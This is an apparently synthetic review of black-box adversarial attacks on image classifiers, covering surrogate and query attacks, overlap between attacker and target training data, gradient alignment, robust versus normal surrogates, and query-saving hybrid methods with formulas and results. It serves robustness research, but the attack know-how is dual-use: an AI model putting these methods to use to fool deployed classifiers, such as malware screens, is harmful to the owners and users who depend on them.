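# Pretrained and query-refined surrogate models in black-box attacks when training data only partly overlap

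## Surrogates, queries and what the attacker knows about the data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too small for a person to notice but still make the classifier label a photograph of a cat "lorry". The changed image is x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the change. Researchers cap the size of δ with a perturbation budget ε, so that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε under a chosen norm. Under the most common one, the ℓ∞ norm, the budget limits how far any single colour value may move. A frequent choice is 16/255, or 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm instead measures the straight-line distance between the two images. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong class that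 the attacker chose beforehand, which is much harder.

An attacker who has the whole model, including its parameters, can find δ by using the gradient of the loss, a number measuring how wrong the model's outputs are. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the direction in which to change every colour value at once. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks, describes how the field went from taking a single step along this gradient to projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small ones. Each step replaces x with Π(x + α · sign(∇ℓ(x))), where ℓ is the loss, α is the step size and Π returns any colour value that has left the budget to within it. For a targeted attack, the steps instead lower the loss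 for the chosen class. PGD is still the standard attack when the attacker has the whole model.

An attack is harder when the attacker cannot see the parameters or training data of the target, the classifier under attack. A surrogate is a model that the attacker has full access to and uses as a stand-in for the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or a related method on the surrogate alone, then submits the finished image to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a strict form of this condition, in which the attacker has full access to one or more surrogates and makes no queries to the target while building the example. Success on the surrogate is a poor guide to success on the target. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) argue in *SoK* that whether the image works on the target depends on how closely the two models' decision boundaries agree near that image.

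A query attack can work without a surrogate. The attacker submits an image, reads the target's output, changes the image and tries again. With score feedback, the target returns confidence values, which the attacker can use to estimate the missing gradient. The attacker shifts the image x by a small amount μ in a random direction u, measures the change in the loss ℓ, and averages u · [ℓ(x + μu) − ℓ(x)]/μ over many directions. Each direction requires a query. An input from ImageNet, the public collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research, has about 150,000 colour values, so undirected guessing takes many queries.

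With label feedback, the target returns only the predicted class, which most small changes to an image don't alter. Label attacks therefore usually start from an image that already has the desired wrong class and move it towards the original while staying on the wrong side of the boundary. In 2023 Suya and colleagues found that the best label attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores succeeded nearly every time within the same limit.

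A hybrid attack combines a surrogate with queries to the target. The surrogate can supply a starting image that already comes close to fooling the target, or narrow down the directions worth trying. The attacker can also use the target's answers to improve the surrogate, either by retraining it on them or by deciding how much weight to give each member of a set of surrogates. A surrogate adjusted in this way is called a query-refined surrogate. A pretrained surrogate is one that somebody else trained and released, and it can be query-refined too.

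Early work made almost no use of pretrained surrogates. The attacker collected some images, had the target label them, and trained a substitute model on the labelled images. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) observe in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* that each of the target's answers depends on its whole training set, so an attacker who queries it learns about that data indirectly, however little of it they hold.

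### Sorting attacks by what the attacker has

Suya and colleagues sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers along four axes, based on what each attack assumes about the attacker. Earlier surveys had mostly grouped attacks by technique.

One axis is whether the attacker can query the target. A malware writer may never see the output of the classifier that screens the program, whereas someone running an encrypted copy of a model on their own hardware can query it as often as they like. The next axis is feedback. The scheme is finer than the split into scores and labels because it separates targets that return every score from those that return only the top few, as many commercial services do.

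The other two axes describe data. Quantity asks whether the attacker has enough images to train a decent model. The authors set no threshold, though they suggest one could require a surrogate whose accuracy falls within some chosen margin of the target's. Quality asks how far the attacker's data overlap with the target's, and it has three levels:

- No overlap: the two share neither the kind of image nor the labels.
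- Partial overlap: they share some of the images' features or some of the labels, as when a private training set includes a few public collections.
- Complete overlap: the attacker has the target's own training data, or data sampled from the same underlying distribution with the same labels.

Suya and colleagues define overlap in terms of distributions rather than datasets, because they consider the distribution more fundamental and a dataset only a sample from it. Suppose two teams photograph dogs in the same parks on different days. They share no files, but classifiers trained on the two sets will rely on much the same features, such as ears, fur and grass. Counting shared files would put the overlap at zero and miss nearly everything that helps the attacker.

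The literature often conflates three kinds of overlap. Image overlap is the share of training images that the surrogate and target have in common, which Richards and colleagues compute as the number of shared images divided by the size of the larger training set. Two models trained on 30,000 images each, 15,000 of them shared, have an image overlap of 50%. Class overlap is the share of output classes in common. A surrogate that distinguishes cats, dogs, horses and sheep has a class overlap of 50% with a target that distinguishes cats, dogs, lorries and ships. Distribution overlap means that the images come from the same kind of source, as in the dog-park case, whether or not any image appears in both sets.

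Two training sets can share no images and still count as completely overlapping. Richards and colleagues split a standard dataset in half, with one half for each model. When the classes are also the same, the 2023 definition counts this as complete overlap because both halves come from one distribution. (Suya and colleagues classify the paper under no and partial overlap, which fits its experiments on classes better than its experiments on images.) "No overlap" in one paper may therefore be "complete overlap" in another, and a reader who compares their success rates without checking the definitions will draw the wrong conclusion.

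An attacker often cannot find out how far the surrogate's classes overlap with the target's. Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that grades patients' pain from their faces. A patient seeking drugs might want to fool the system and could collect images of faces, but medicine has many competing ways to classify pain, and the patient would not know which one the hospital uses.

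A surrogate trained on exactly the same data as the target is still an imperfect copy of it, because two training runs on identical data produce different parameters. The clearest evidence comes from speech recognition, so it applies to images only by analogy. *TransferBreaker* (2026) compares attacks on a privately trained speech model. In one attack, the surrogate has the same training data, architecture, starting point and training procedure as the target, and only the random seed differs. The percentage of words the target gets wrong is still 8 to 9 points lower under this attack than under one with direct access to the target's parameters.

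### A released model as hidden access to data

Pretrained surrogates are hard to place on the data axes. Suppose a firm trains a classifier on consumer photographs and keeps both secret. The attacker has no photographs but downloads a public model that a laboratory trained on a similar unreleased collection and runs PGD on it.

This attacker has no images from the firm's collection or from the public model's training data. The two collections are similar, however, and the attacker benefits from that similarity because the public model's parameters reflect the data it was trained on. Suya and colleagues therefore record the quantity of the attacker's data as zero and judge its quality by the released model's training data. The attack in the example counts as complete overlap.

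This seems the right way to classify attacks, but an attacker who does not know what data either model was trained on cannot tell which row of the taxonomy applies. A researcher can choose two models with known training sets and then work out the row.

The target may also have been trained on public data. Developers commonly adapt a model trained on ImageNet to their own task, so a private bird classifier can share training data with an ImageNet surrogate even if its owner never released any bird images. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* by testing their attack both on targets adapted from ImageNet models and on targets trained from scratch.

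### The crowded cells and the empty ones

The table below summarizes the survey by Suya and colleagues as of 2023. A dash means they found no attack for that combination.

| Overlap and quantity of data | No queries | Label only | Top few scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, little or no data | Pretrained surrogates with adapted losses | Many query attacks | One attack | Many query attacks |
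| None, ample data | – | – | – | – |
| Partial, little or no data | Pretrained surrogates, four attacks | – | – | One attack |
| Partial, ample data | – | – | – | – |
| Complete, little or no data | Most transfer attacks | Substitutes trained on synthetic images, among others | – | Surrogates that save queries; surrogates refined with queries |
| Complete, ample data | Surrogates and generators trained for transfer | Two attacks | – | Generators tuned with queries |

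The top row looks fuller than it should because it includes query attacks, which use no outside data. They were put there for convenience, so the row is not evidence that unrelated data are useful.

Methods that save queries with a pretrained surrogate and methods that refine surrogates with the target's answers both fall in the category of complete overlap and full scores. The authors' own comparison of query counts also gives the attacker full scores and a set of surrogates. These conditions are the most favourable for a hybrid attack, because the surrogate comes from data like the target's and every query returns as much information as a classifier can give. Query savings published before 2023 should be read as results for these conditions.

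The table's row for ample data with partial overlap is empty, though Suya and colleagues call limited overlap with plentiful data "perhaps the most relevant practical scenario". An attacker can easily gather large numbers of roughly similar images from the internet but can rarely sample from a company's private collection. Suya and colleagues suspect that the gaps in the table reflect technical difficulty as well as neglect. To test this in another thinly covered part of the table, they took a strong attack designed for targets that return full scores and adapted it to targets that return only the top score. The adapted attack beat the one existing method for that setting but mostly lost to an attack that uses only the label.

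*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) begins to fill some of the gaps. In it, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues object that nearly all the transfer attacks they list were tested on surrogates and targets with the same training data and labels. They scraped about two million images from services such as Flickr and Google's image search and trained surrogates on a cleaned subset, with roughly 1,000 training images per class. Their largest surrogates had 25 classes, 10 of which were absent from the ImageNet targets. The paper describes this as no overlap, by which it means no shared images. In the 2023 terms it is ample data with partial overlap, since the team searched for pictures of ImageNet classes.

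Perturbations built on three of the larger scraped-data surrogates lowered the targets' accuracy by 54% on average, compared with 58% for ImageNet surrogates of the same architectures. The advantage of shared data was larger with four surrogates. For one set of architectures, the ImageNet surrogates lowered accuracy by 72% and the scraped-data surrogates by 58%. Part of that difference may come from shared classes rather than shared images, because the ImageNet surrogates also had all 1,000 of the target's classes.

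Jalwana and colleagues then let the attacker query for labels, which moves the work into the neighbouring empty cell. They generated images close to the target's decision boundary, had the target label them and trained surrogates on those labels. With 10,000 such images per class, the attack improved by 5.1% over pure transfer. They tried this only with two-class surrogates, so the evidence for this cell is still limited.

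Liu and colleagues use less data, between 1,000 and 9,000 images, which places their work in the cells next to the empty row. They compute gradients on those images with a pretrained model, train a second network to compress the gradients, and have an ordinary query attack draw its random directions from the compressed space. Against a bird classifier adapted from ImageNet, an unaided label attack needed about 10,000 queries to reduce accuracy to 66%, while the guided attack needed fewer than 1,000. The target's link to ImageNet could explain some of the saving, but it cannot explain all of the method's benefit, because the method also reduced the median ℓ2 distance needed to fool a bird classifier trained from scratch, from 1.81 to about 0.6.

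Replacing the ImageNet pictures with celebrity faces gave about 0.76, still far better than no guidance. Raising the share of bird-related classes among the attacker's images from 0 to 30% improved the attack further. These experiments used 100 images per target. Neither this paper nor the one by Jalwana and colleagues tests a target that returns only its top few scores.

Much current work still uses matched data. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) studies when randomly resizing the image during the attack helps transfer. It pairs surrogates and targets from different architecture families so that similar design cannot explain the results, but both models in each pair are ImageNet models.

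## Why models trained on similar data make the same mistakes

A transfer attack can succeed only if the change that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) calculates how much of the effect carries over when the change to the input is small.

Write g for the gradient of the target's loss at an image x, and ĝ for the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same image. If the change δ is small, the target's loss moves almost in a straight line:

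ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · g

The attacker cannot compute g, so they take a step of length ε along ĝ instead, which makes δ equal to ε · ĝ/‖ĝ‖. Substituting this into the first line gives the rise in the target's loss:

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients, and its cosine is the gradient alignment. An alignment of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the alignment is negative, the attacker's step makes the target more accurate. An attacker with full access steps along g itself, so the alignment is 1 and the rise is ε · ‖g‖, the most a step of this length can achieve under the approximation.

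Suppose that ε is 0.5, the target's gradient has length 4 and the alignment is 0.2. A step in the surrogate's direction raises the target's loss by 0.4, compared with 2.0 under full access. An attacker with neither a surrogate nor queries could only guess a direction. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and in that many dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√3072, or 0.018, with any given gradient. A random step would typically change the loss by about 0.036, roughly an eleventh of the surrogate's effect, and half the time it would lower the loss.

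A higher loss does not always mean a misclassification. In this example, the transfer attack succeeds if the target changes its answer once its loss rises by 0.3. If the loss must rise by 1.0, only the attacker with full access succeeds. The transfer attacker would need a budget 2.5 times as large, and the straight-line approximation may fail over that distance.

The calculation above uses the ℓ2 norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the step depends only on the signs in ĝ, so its effect depends on how often the surrogate's signs match the target's, especially where the target's gradient is large.

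### Gradient size, alignment and stability

Demontis and colleagues used this account to define three measurable quantities: the size of the target's gradient, the gradient alignment, and the variability of the surrogate's loss. Their main experiment used handwritten eights and nines from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. They trained targets on 5,900 images and surrogates on another 5,900, so the two sets shared no images but came from the same distribution. They used six kinds of classifier, including linear models, small neural networks and random forests (sets of decision trees that vote). Each kind had a flexible version and a constrained version, whose training settings kept the model simpler.

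The size of the gradient, ‖g‖, depends only on the target, not on the surrogate. For every kind of classifier that has gradients, the constrained version had smaller gradients than the flexible one and made fewer errors when the attacker had full access. This pattern does not hold across different kinds of classifier, since the flexible logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

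Gradient alignment is a property of a pair of models, here the surrogate and the target. When it was higher, the perturbation built on the surrogate was more similar to the one built on the target, and the transfer attack did a larger share of the damage possible with full access to the target. Both relationships were statistically significant. An attacker can't measure alignment without the target's gradient, but a researcher with both models can compute it quickly without running an attack.

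Variability is the variance of the surrogate's loss at an attacked image when the surrogate is retrained on fresh samples from the same distribution. If it is high, PGD may climb to a peak that exists only in that surrogate. In the experiment, surrogates with more variable losses transferred worse, and the constrained versions were better surrogates on average. They remained useful with only a fifth of the surrogate training data (1,180 images). But the attack had to change an image more before even the constrained surrogate misclassified it.

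A second experiment, on Android malware, confirmed the main findings. The attacker could only add features to a program, up to 30 of them, to avoid breaking it. Random forests behaved differently in the two experiments. On digits they failed under tiny perturbations because some trees relied on very small thresholds. One tree separated eights from nines by checking whether a single pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 attack changes nearly every pixel and so crosses many such thresholds, whereas the malware attack changed few features and did not affect most trees.

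These were small models with two classes, and the explanation fits larger networks less well. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) recorded gradients during attacks on models for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that surrogate and target gradients were almost at right angles. Yet in the same study, transfer attacks between normally trained models made the target predict the attacker's chosen wrong class for more than 60% of images on both datasets.

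The formula is consistent with this. In thousands of dimensions, a cosine close to zero can still be several times what a random direction would give. PGD also adds up many gradients, and some of their noise probably cancels out. *The Scissors Effect* indirectly supports the second explanation. Alignment averaged over the attack's ten steps predicted which images would change outcome when the attack used random resizing, while alignment at the original image did not. The averaged measure was predictive in all eight pairs of models, though the median correlation was only 0.22.

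### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation for why two separately trained models would have aligned gradients. They call any function of the image a feature, and they call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct class. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, this means that the average of y · f(x) is positive for a feature f. The feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst change the budget allows.

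The shape of a dog's ears is a robustly useful feature because no tiny perturbation can make them look like a cat's. A fragile feature, such as a faint texture, may predict "dog" just as well on ordinary photographs, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor the ears over the texture.

The hypothesis predicts that attacks will transfer between models with no training images in common. A fragile correlation between texture and class is a property of the data distribution, so it appears in any large sample. In the dog-park example, both teams' classifiers will learn it, and a perturbation that reverses it will fool both. In the formula, the shared fragile features give the two gradients a common component. This would explain why Demontis and colleagues could attack digit classifiers with surrogates trained on none of the same images.

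To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 training images until a normal model assigned them to a wrong class, then relabelled them with that class, so a person would see dogs labelled as cats. They trained a fresh model on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It classified about 63% of them correctly when the wrong classes were random, and about 44% when the wrong class was always the next one in the list, compared with 10% by chance. The lower figure is the stronger evidence because visible features in that version were consistently paired with the wrong label, so the model could only have learned the right answers from patterns that the perturbations had added.

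The main objection came from Preetum Nakkiran in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He constructed perturbations that fooled one model but not other models for the same task. A model trained on images altered this way and relabelled did not learn to classify real photographs. He concluded that some adversarial examples exploit the quirks of a single model and contain no useful feature of the data.

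Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features, and that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer, as their hypothesis predicts for perturbations without shared features. The reply is convincing about transfer, but it narrows the claim. The hypothesis explains why some perturbations transfer, but it does not predict how much of a perturbation built on a given surrogate will exploit shared features rather than quirks of that surrogate. The variability measured by Demontis and colleagues is probably related to these quirks, since a quirk that disappears when the surrogate is retrained cannot be a property of the distribution.

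### The same data with different training

Two models trained on the same images can make different mistakes if they are trained differently, as adversarial training shows. In adversarial training, the developer perturbs the training images to fool the model and trains it to classify them correctly anyway, so the model gains little from fragile features. A model trained this way is called a robust model, and one trained in the ordinary way is called a normal model.

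In 2019 Suya and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 targets using a set of three normal surrogate models and a set of two robust ones. Images made with the normal set transferred directly to a robust target 10.1% of the time, compared with 40.7% for the robust set. Against a normal target, the rates were 63.6% for the normal set and 18.4% for the robust set.

The rates for the two targets can't be compared, because attacks on the normal target had to produce a chosen class, while those on the robust target could produce any wrong class. The surrogates also differed in design. The normal ones were small, simple networks called LeNets, and the robust ones were a DenseNet and a ResNet, which are much deeper. This difference can't easily explain why the ranking reversed when the target changed, because the normal target was itself a DenseNet, and the robust surrogates did worse against it even though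 they included the closest match in architecture. None of the 31 possible combinations of the five surrogates worked well against both targets.

Each comparison uses the same target, so the size of the target's gradient does not change. To first order, the difference must therefore come from the surrogates, whose gradients may be better aligned with the target's or more stable.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, removed the difference in architecture by using a normal and a robust ResNet-50, both ImageNet classifiers. They attacked only images that every model in the comparison had classified correctly. With PGD and a budget of 4/255, perturbations built on the normal model fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and perturbations built on the robust model fooled the normal one 5.6% of the time. Six attacks designed to transfer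 well did little better, and none exceeded 6.4% in either direction.

The pattern also holds across many more models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine attacks on 181 models, most of them targets. On CIFAR-10, normal surrogates raised the error rate of normal targets by 71 percentage points on average, while robust surrogates raised it by at most 22. Against robust targets, normal surrogates added only 2.5 points and robust ones added between 7 and 9. The ImageNet results showed the same pattern, with smaller differences. Earlier benchmarks underestimated the danger to robust models because they mostly used normal surrogates. On robust CIFAR-10 targets, the best attack from a normal surrogate added 4.6 points of error, and the best from a robust surrogate added 17.2.

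One attack, LGV, was an exception. It continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before building perturbations. Starting from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, it added 89.5 points of error to normal targets, while no other attack from that surrogate added more than 27. Fenaux and colleagues believe that the extra training erases the surrogate's robustness. If so, an attacker with suitable training data can make a robust pretrained surrogate more like a normal one without querying the target.

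An attacker may not know whether the target is robust. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much knowing this helps, by comparing a defender who reveals how the target was trained with one who keeps it secret. For 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, revealing it helped the attacker, but by no more than 1.04 percentage points. The gain is small because the defender should nearly always choose a robust model, and an attacker can guess this.

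### Whether robust models make better surrogates

*Defense That Attacks* reached a different conclusion about normal targets. It tested four small architectures as surrogates against eight larger ones, with a normal and a robust version of each, on 2,000 ImageNet images. Perturbations from robust surrogates reduced the accuracy of robust targets to 13.2%, compared with 48.1% for perturbations from normal surrogates. They also reduced the accuracy of normal targets more, to 26.6% compared with 32.9%. The paper therefore argues that robust models make better surrogates in general.

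The table below shows where the studies agree.

| Study | Images | Attack budget (ℓ∞) | Better surrogate against normal targets | Better surrogate against robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suya and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | About 13/255 | Normal | Robust |
| Fenaux and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Normal | Robust |
| Fenaux and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | Normal | Robust |
| *The Scissors Effect* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Normal | – |
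| *The Scissors Effect* | ImageNet | 16/255 | Robust | – |
| *Defense That Attacks* | ImageNet | 16/255 | Robust | Robust |

Every study that tested robust targets found that robust surrogates worked better against them. Studies disagree only about normal targets, where robust surrogates did better only on ImageNet with the largest budget.

How strongly the surrogate was trained to resist attacks also affects how often attacks transfer. *The Scissors Effect* compares versions of one ResNet-50 that differ only in the perturbation budget used in their training. With an attack budget of 16/255, attacks crafted on the normally trained version fooled a normally trained target of another architecture 41.2% of the time. The rate rose to 88.4% for the version trained at 0.5/255, then fell to 78.4% at 2/255 and 44.4% at 8/255, only slightly above the rate for the normally trained version.

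This suggests that the ratio between the training and attack budgets matters. The robust models in *Defense That Attacks* were trained at 2/255, and the attack had eight times that budget. Fenaux and colleagues took their robust models from a public leaderboard that tests resistance at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and gave their attacks the same budgets. A surrogate that resists small changes forces the attacker to alter larger, more visible features. Normal targets use those features too, so the attack can transfer if its budget is large enough to alter them. Otherwise, the attacker would do better to exploit the fragile features of a normal surrogate. However, none of these studies varied both budgets on both datasets, so the small size of CIFAR-10 images remains another possible explanation.

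Fenaux and colleagues found no clear correlation between how robust a surrogate is and how well its attacks transfer. This doesn't contradict *Defense That Attacks*, which compared robust models with normal ones, whereas Fenaux and colleagues compared robust models with each other, using only CIFAR-10 and robust targets. They ranked the models by robustness, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking and used it to attack the other robust models. The correlation coefficients for the nine attacks were between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten surrogates, a coefficient has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It was also poorly suited to detecting a relationship that rises and then falls, as in the ResNet-50 comparison.

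Wang and colleagues object to large budgets altogether, warning that a change as large as 16/255 may spoil the picture for any model and so reveal nothing about shared weaknesses. At that budget, plain PGD fooled normal ImageNet targets 78.5% of the time on average with a robust surrogate and 6.2% with a normal ResNet-50 surrogate. But both attacks used the same budget, so the size of the change can't explain the gap. The robust surrogate must have directed the change to places that matter to other models.

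*Defense That Attacks* provides some evidence of which parts of an image models rely on. In a picture of an ostrich, the pixels that most influenced a robust DenseNet were on the head, body and legs, while a normal DenseNet relied on patches of feather and background. Wang and colleagues also found that robust models with different architectures are sensitive to similar regions of an image.

Attacks limited to the smaller perturbation budget of 4/255 show whether models share weaknesses that even a tiny change can exploit. PGD examples made on one of four robust ImageNet classifiers with different architectures fooled the others only 5.8% of the time. That is still about a fifth of PGD's success rate with full access to the same models. The strongest specialised transfer attack reached only 5.9%. Transfer was much higher, at 80.4%, between defences that clean an image before passing it to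 a classifier, but those defences all used the same classifier, so this result is weak evidence about models trained separately.

The choice of attack can also change the comparison. Many transfer attacks randomly resize and pad the image at each step, a technique called input diversity. In *The Scissors Effect*, this technique raised the success rate of a normal ImageNet surrogate from 44.0% to 58.6% but lowered that of a robust one from 76.0% to 65.7%. The effect was only a few points on CIFAR-10 and close to zero on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

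The proposed explanation is that a normal model's gradient is noisy, and averaging it over many resized views removes some of the noise. A robust model's gradient has little noise to remove, so resizing mostly distorts it. Measurements on 15 ImageNet surrogates largely fit this explanation. Averaging over resized views made the attack direction less variable for all six normal models and more variable for eight of the nine robust ones. The exception was the ResNet-50 trained at 8/255, whose gradient was as noisy as a normal model's. Resizing should therefore have helped this model, but it made its attacks 6.6 points worse, which the explanation does not account for.

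A benchmark that uses input diversity will therefore underrate robust surrogates. This alone probably can't explain why the studies' results for normal targets conflict, because the robust ImageNet surrogate still outperformed the normal one with resizing.

Differences in scoring make the figures harder to compare. *Defense That Attacks* counts every image, including those that the target misclassifies without an attack. Its robust models classified only 50% to 72% of unaltered images correctly, so much of the error on robust targets was not caused by the attack. Fenaux and colleagues subtract such errors, and Wang and colleagues exclude the misclassified images. Results also vary with the software. *The Scissors Effect* reports success rates of 68.6% and 42.2% for nominally the same attack, surrogate and target in two public code libraries with different default settings.

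## How a pretrained surrogate saves queries

Even without changing the surrogate, an attacker can use it to create a starting image for the query attack or to choose which directions to try at each step. Researchers judge both uses by the number of queries saved, since a service may charge for each query and may notice a long series of nearly identical images.

### Starting from a failed transfer

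The hybrid attack that Suya and colleagues built in 2019 begins as a transfer attack. The attacker runs 100 steps of PGD on the summed losses of a set of surrogates and submits the resulting image to the target. If the target returns the chosen class, the attack has used one query and the attacker moves on to the next image. If not, the attacker runs an ordinary query attack that starts from the failed image. The perturbation budget still limits the distance from the original photograph, so starting from the failed image doesn't allow a larger change.

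This should help if models for the same task have similar decision boundaries. An image that fools the surrogates but not the target may still have moved most of the way to the target's boundary. Suya and colleagues tested the idea with two query attacks that need score feedback. NES estimates the gradient from random directions, and AutoZOOM does the same in a smaller space learned by a compression network. On normal targets, each attack had to make the target predict the least likely wrong class, which should be the hardest to reach.

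The table gives the average number of queries per adversarial example, including queries spent on images where the attack failed. The last two columns cover only the images that did not transfer directly.

| Normal target and query attack | Direct transfers | All images, original start | All images, surrogate start | Non-transfers, original start | Non-transfers, surrogate start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
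| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 1,610 | 282 | 3,248 | 770 |
| MNIST, NES | 62.8% | 3,284 | 1,000 | 8,254 | 3,376 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 | 2,143 | 781 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 63.6% | 1,091 | 340 | 1,632 | 934 |
| ImageNet, AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 44,354 | 30,089 | 45,166 | 31,174 |
| ImageNet, NES | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 | 19,030 | 14,939 |

On CIFAR-10 with AutoZOOM, the surrogates reduced the average number of queries from 1,203 to 276, or by 77%. Nearly two thirds of the images transferred directly and needed one query each, so part of this saving did not come from better starting points. On the remaining images, the average fell from 2,143 to 781. Over all 1,000 images, the hybrid attack saved about 846,000 queries, between 40% and 58% of them through direct transfers. The exact share depends on how many of the non-transferring images the unaided attack solved, which cannot be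 determined from the averages.

ImageNet gives a cleaner test of starting points because so few images transferred. With NES the cost fell from 18,797 to 14,430, a saving of 23%, and both versions succeeded on every image. About nine tenths of that saving came from images that had failed to transfer. So a failed candidate is a useful place to start, but the attacker still needs more than 14,000 queries. (Suya and colleagues give a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet image. The averages exceed it, so the real limit must have been higher.)

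Better starting points also let some attacks succeed that would otherwise have run out of queries. On MNIST, with a limit of 4,000 queries per image, NES succeeded on 89.2% of images with the surrogates and 77.5% without them.

A bad surrogate can supply a worse starting point than the original image. When AutoZOOM attacked a robust CIFAR-10 target using starting points from normal surrogates, this happened for 269 of 1,000 images, and the average number of queries fell by only 4%. With robust surrogates, whose attacks transfer better to robust targets, it fell by about 20%.

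The surrogate can also help an attacker who doesn't care which image fools the target. Suya and colleagues ranked images by the number of PGD steps needed to attack them on the surrogates, fewest first, expecting images that are easy to attack on one model to be easy to attack on another. Against the robust CIFAR-10 target, submitting the normal surrogates' candidates in this order produced ten adversarial examples in about 20 queries, compared with about 101 in random order.

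Once the direct transfers ran out, however, ranking candidates by the target's own scores worked better than ranking them by PGD steps. Finding ten more examples took 1,248 queries when the attacker began with the candidates closest to fooling the target, compared with 3,465 when ranking by PGD steps and 26,336 in random order.

These differences are large because the number of queries needed varies so much between images. On ImageNet, the tenth of the non-transferring images that needed the fewest queries took about 1,500 each, while the average over all images was nearly 15,000. The average therefore applies to an attacker who needs particular images, and overstates the number of queries for one who will accept any.

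### Giving every attack the same surrogates

The reported saving in queries also depends on which attack without a surrogate the researchers chose for comparison. *Diversity can be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) compared ODS-RGF, which estimates the target's gradient from directions computed on surrogates, with the Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. The Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the target's scores move the right way.

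The target was an ImageNet ResNet-50, and ODS-RGF used four other pretrained ImageNet classifiers as surrogates. In targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the Square Attack needed 2,317 queries on average and ODS-RGF needed 1,242. The Square Attack succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7% of them.

In 2023 Suya and colleagues objected that one attack had four surrogates while the Square Attack had none. They gave the Square Attack the same surrogates and used them in the simplest way, trying a transfer attack first and running the Square Attack only on images where the transfer failed. This lowered the average to 117 queries and succeeded on every image.

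The original comparison shows that an attacker with four surrogates can beat one with none, but it doesn't show that ODS-RGF uses the surrogates well. The new baseline suggests that it uses them poorly, at least when direct transfers are common. A fair baseline needs access to everything the new method uses. Otherwise, researchers will credit their algorithm with query savings that come from the surrogates.

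The average of 117 queries mostly reflects how well modern transfer attacks work. If the Square Attack had needed its usual 2,317 queries for each image where transfer failed, transfer could have failed on only about 5% of the images. If transfer failed on more, the Square Attack must have finished those images unusually quickly. In either case, the transfer rate is far above the 3.4% seen on ImageNet in 2019.

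The 2019 experiment used a harder choice of target class and three surrogates instead of four, but transfer attacks have also improved since then. Suya and colleagues ran newer attacks from four surrogates with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and the best reached about 85% targeted success on one ImageNet classifier. Another attack's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when they ran it for more than the usual 40 steps. The extra steps run on the surrogates, so they take more computing time but no additional queries.

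Surrogates can save fewer queries when the attack is easy. In the untargeted version of the 2020 experiment, ODS-RGF needed 78 queries with four surrogates, while the Square Attack needed 60 without any.

### Mixing the surrogate's gradient with random directions

A surrogate can also guide the search. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) introduced prior-guided random gradient-free estimation (P-RGF). The prior is the surrogate's gradient, which the attacker uses as an initial guess at the target's gradient.

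The unaided version, RGF, is the usual gradient estimate from random directions, with q of them per step. P-RGF tilts each direction u towards the surrogate's gradient:

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r

Here v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and r is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to v. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the attacker searches only at right angles to v, and at λ = 1 every probe points along v. If d is the number of colour values in the image, λ = 1/d amounts to ordinary random search.

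The best weight depends on the gradient alignment α between surrogate and target. If α is negative, the attacker first reverses v, so a surrogate that reliably points the wrong way is as useful as one that points the right way. Cheng and colleagues chose λ to minimise the expected squared error of the gradient estimate, after rescaling it to the best length, and derived three cases:

- If α² ≤ 1/(d + 2q − 2), then λ = 0.
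- If α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2), then λ = 1.
- Otherwise, λ = (1 − α²)(α²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²dq − α⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1).

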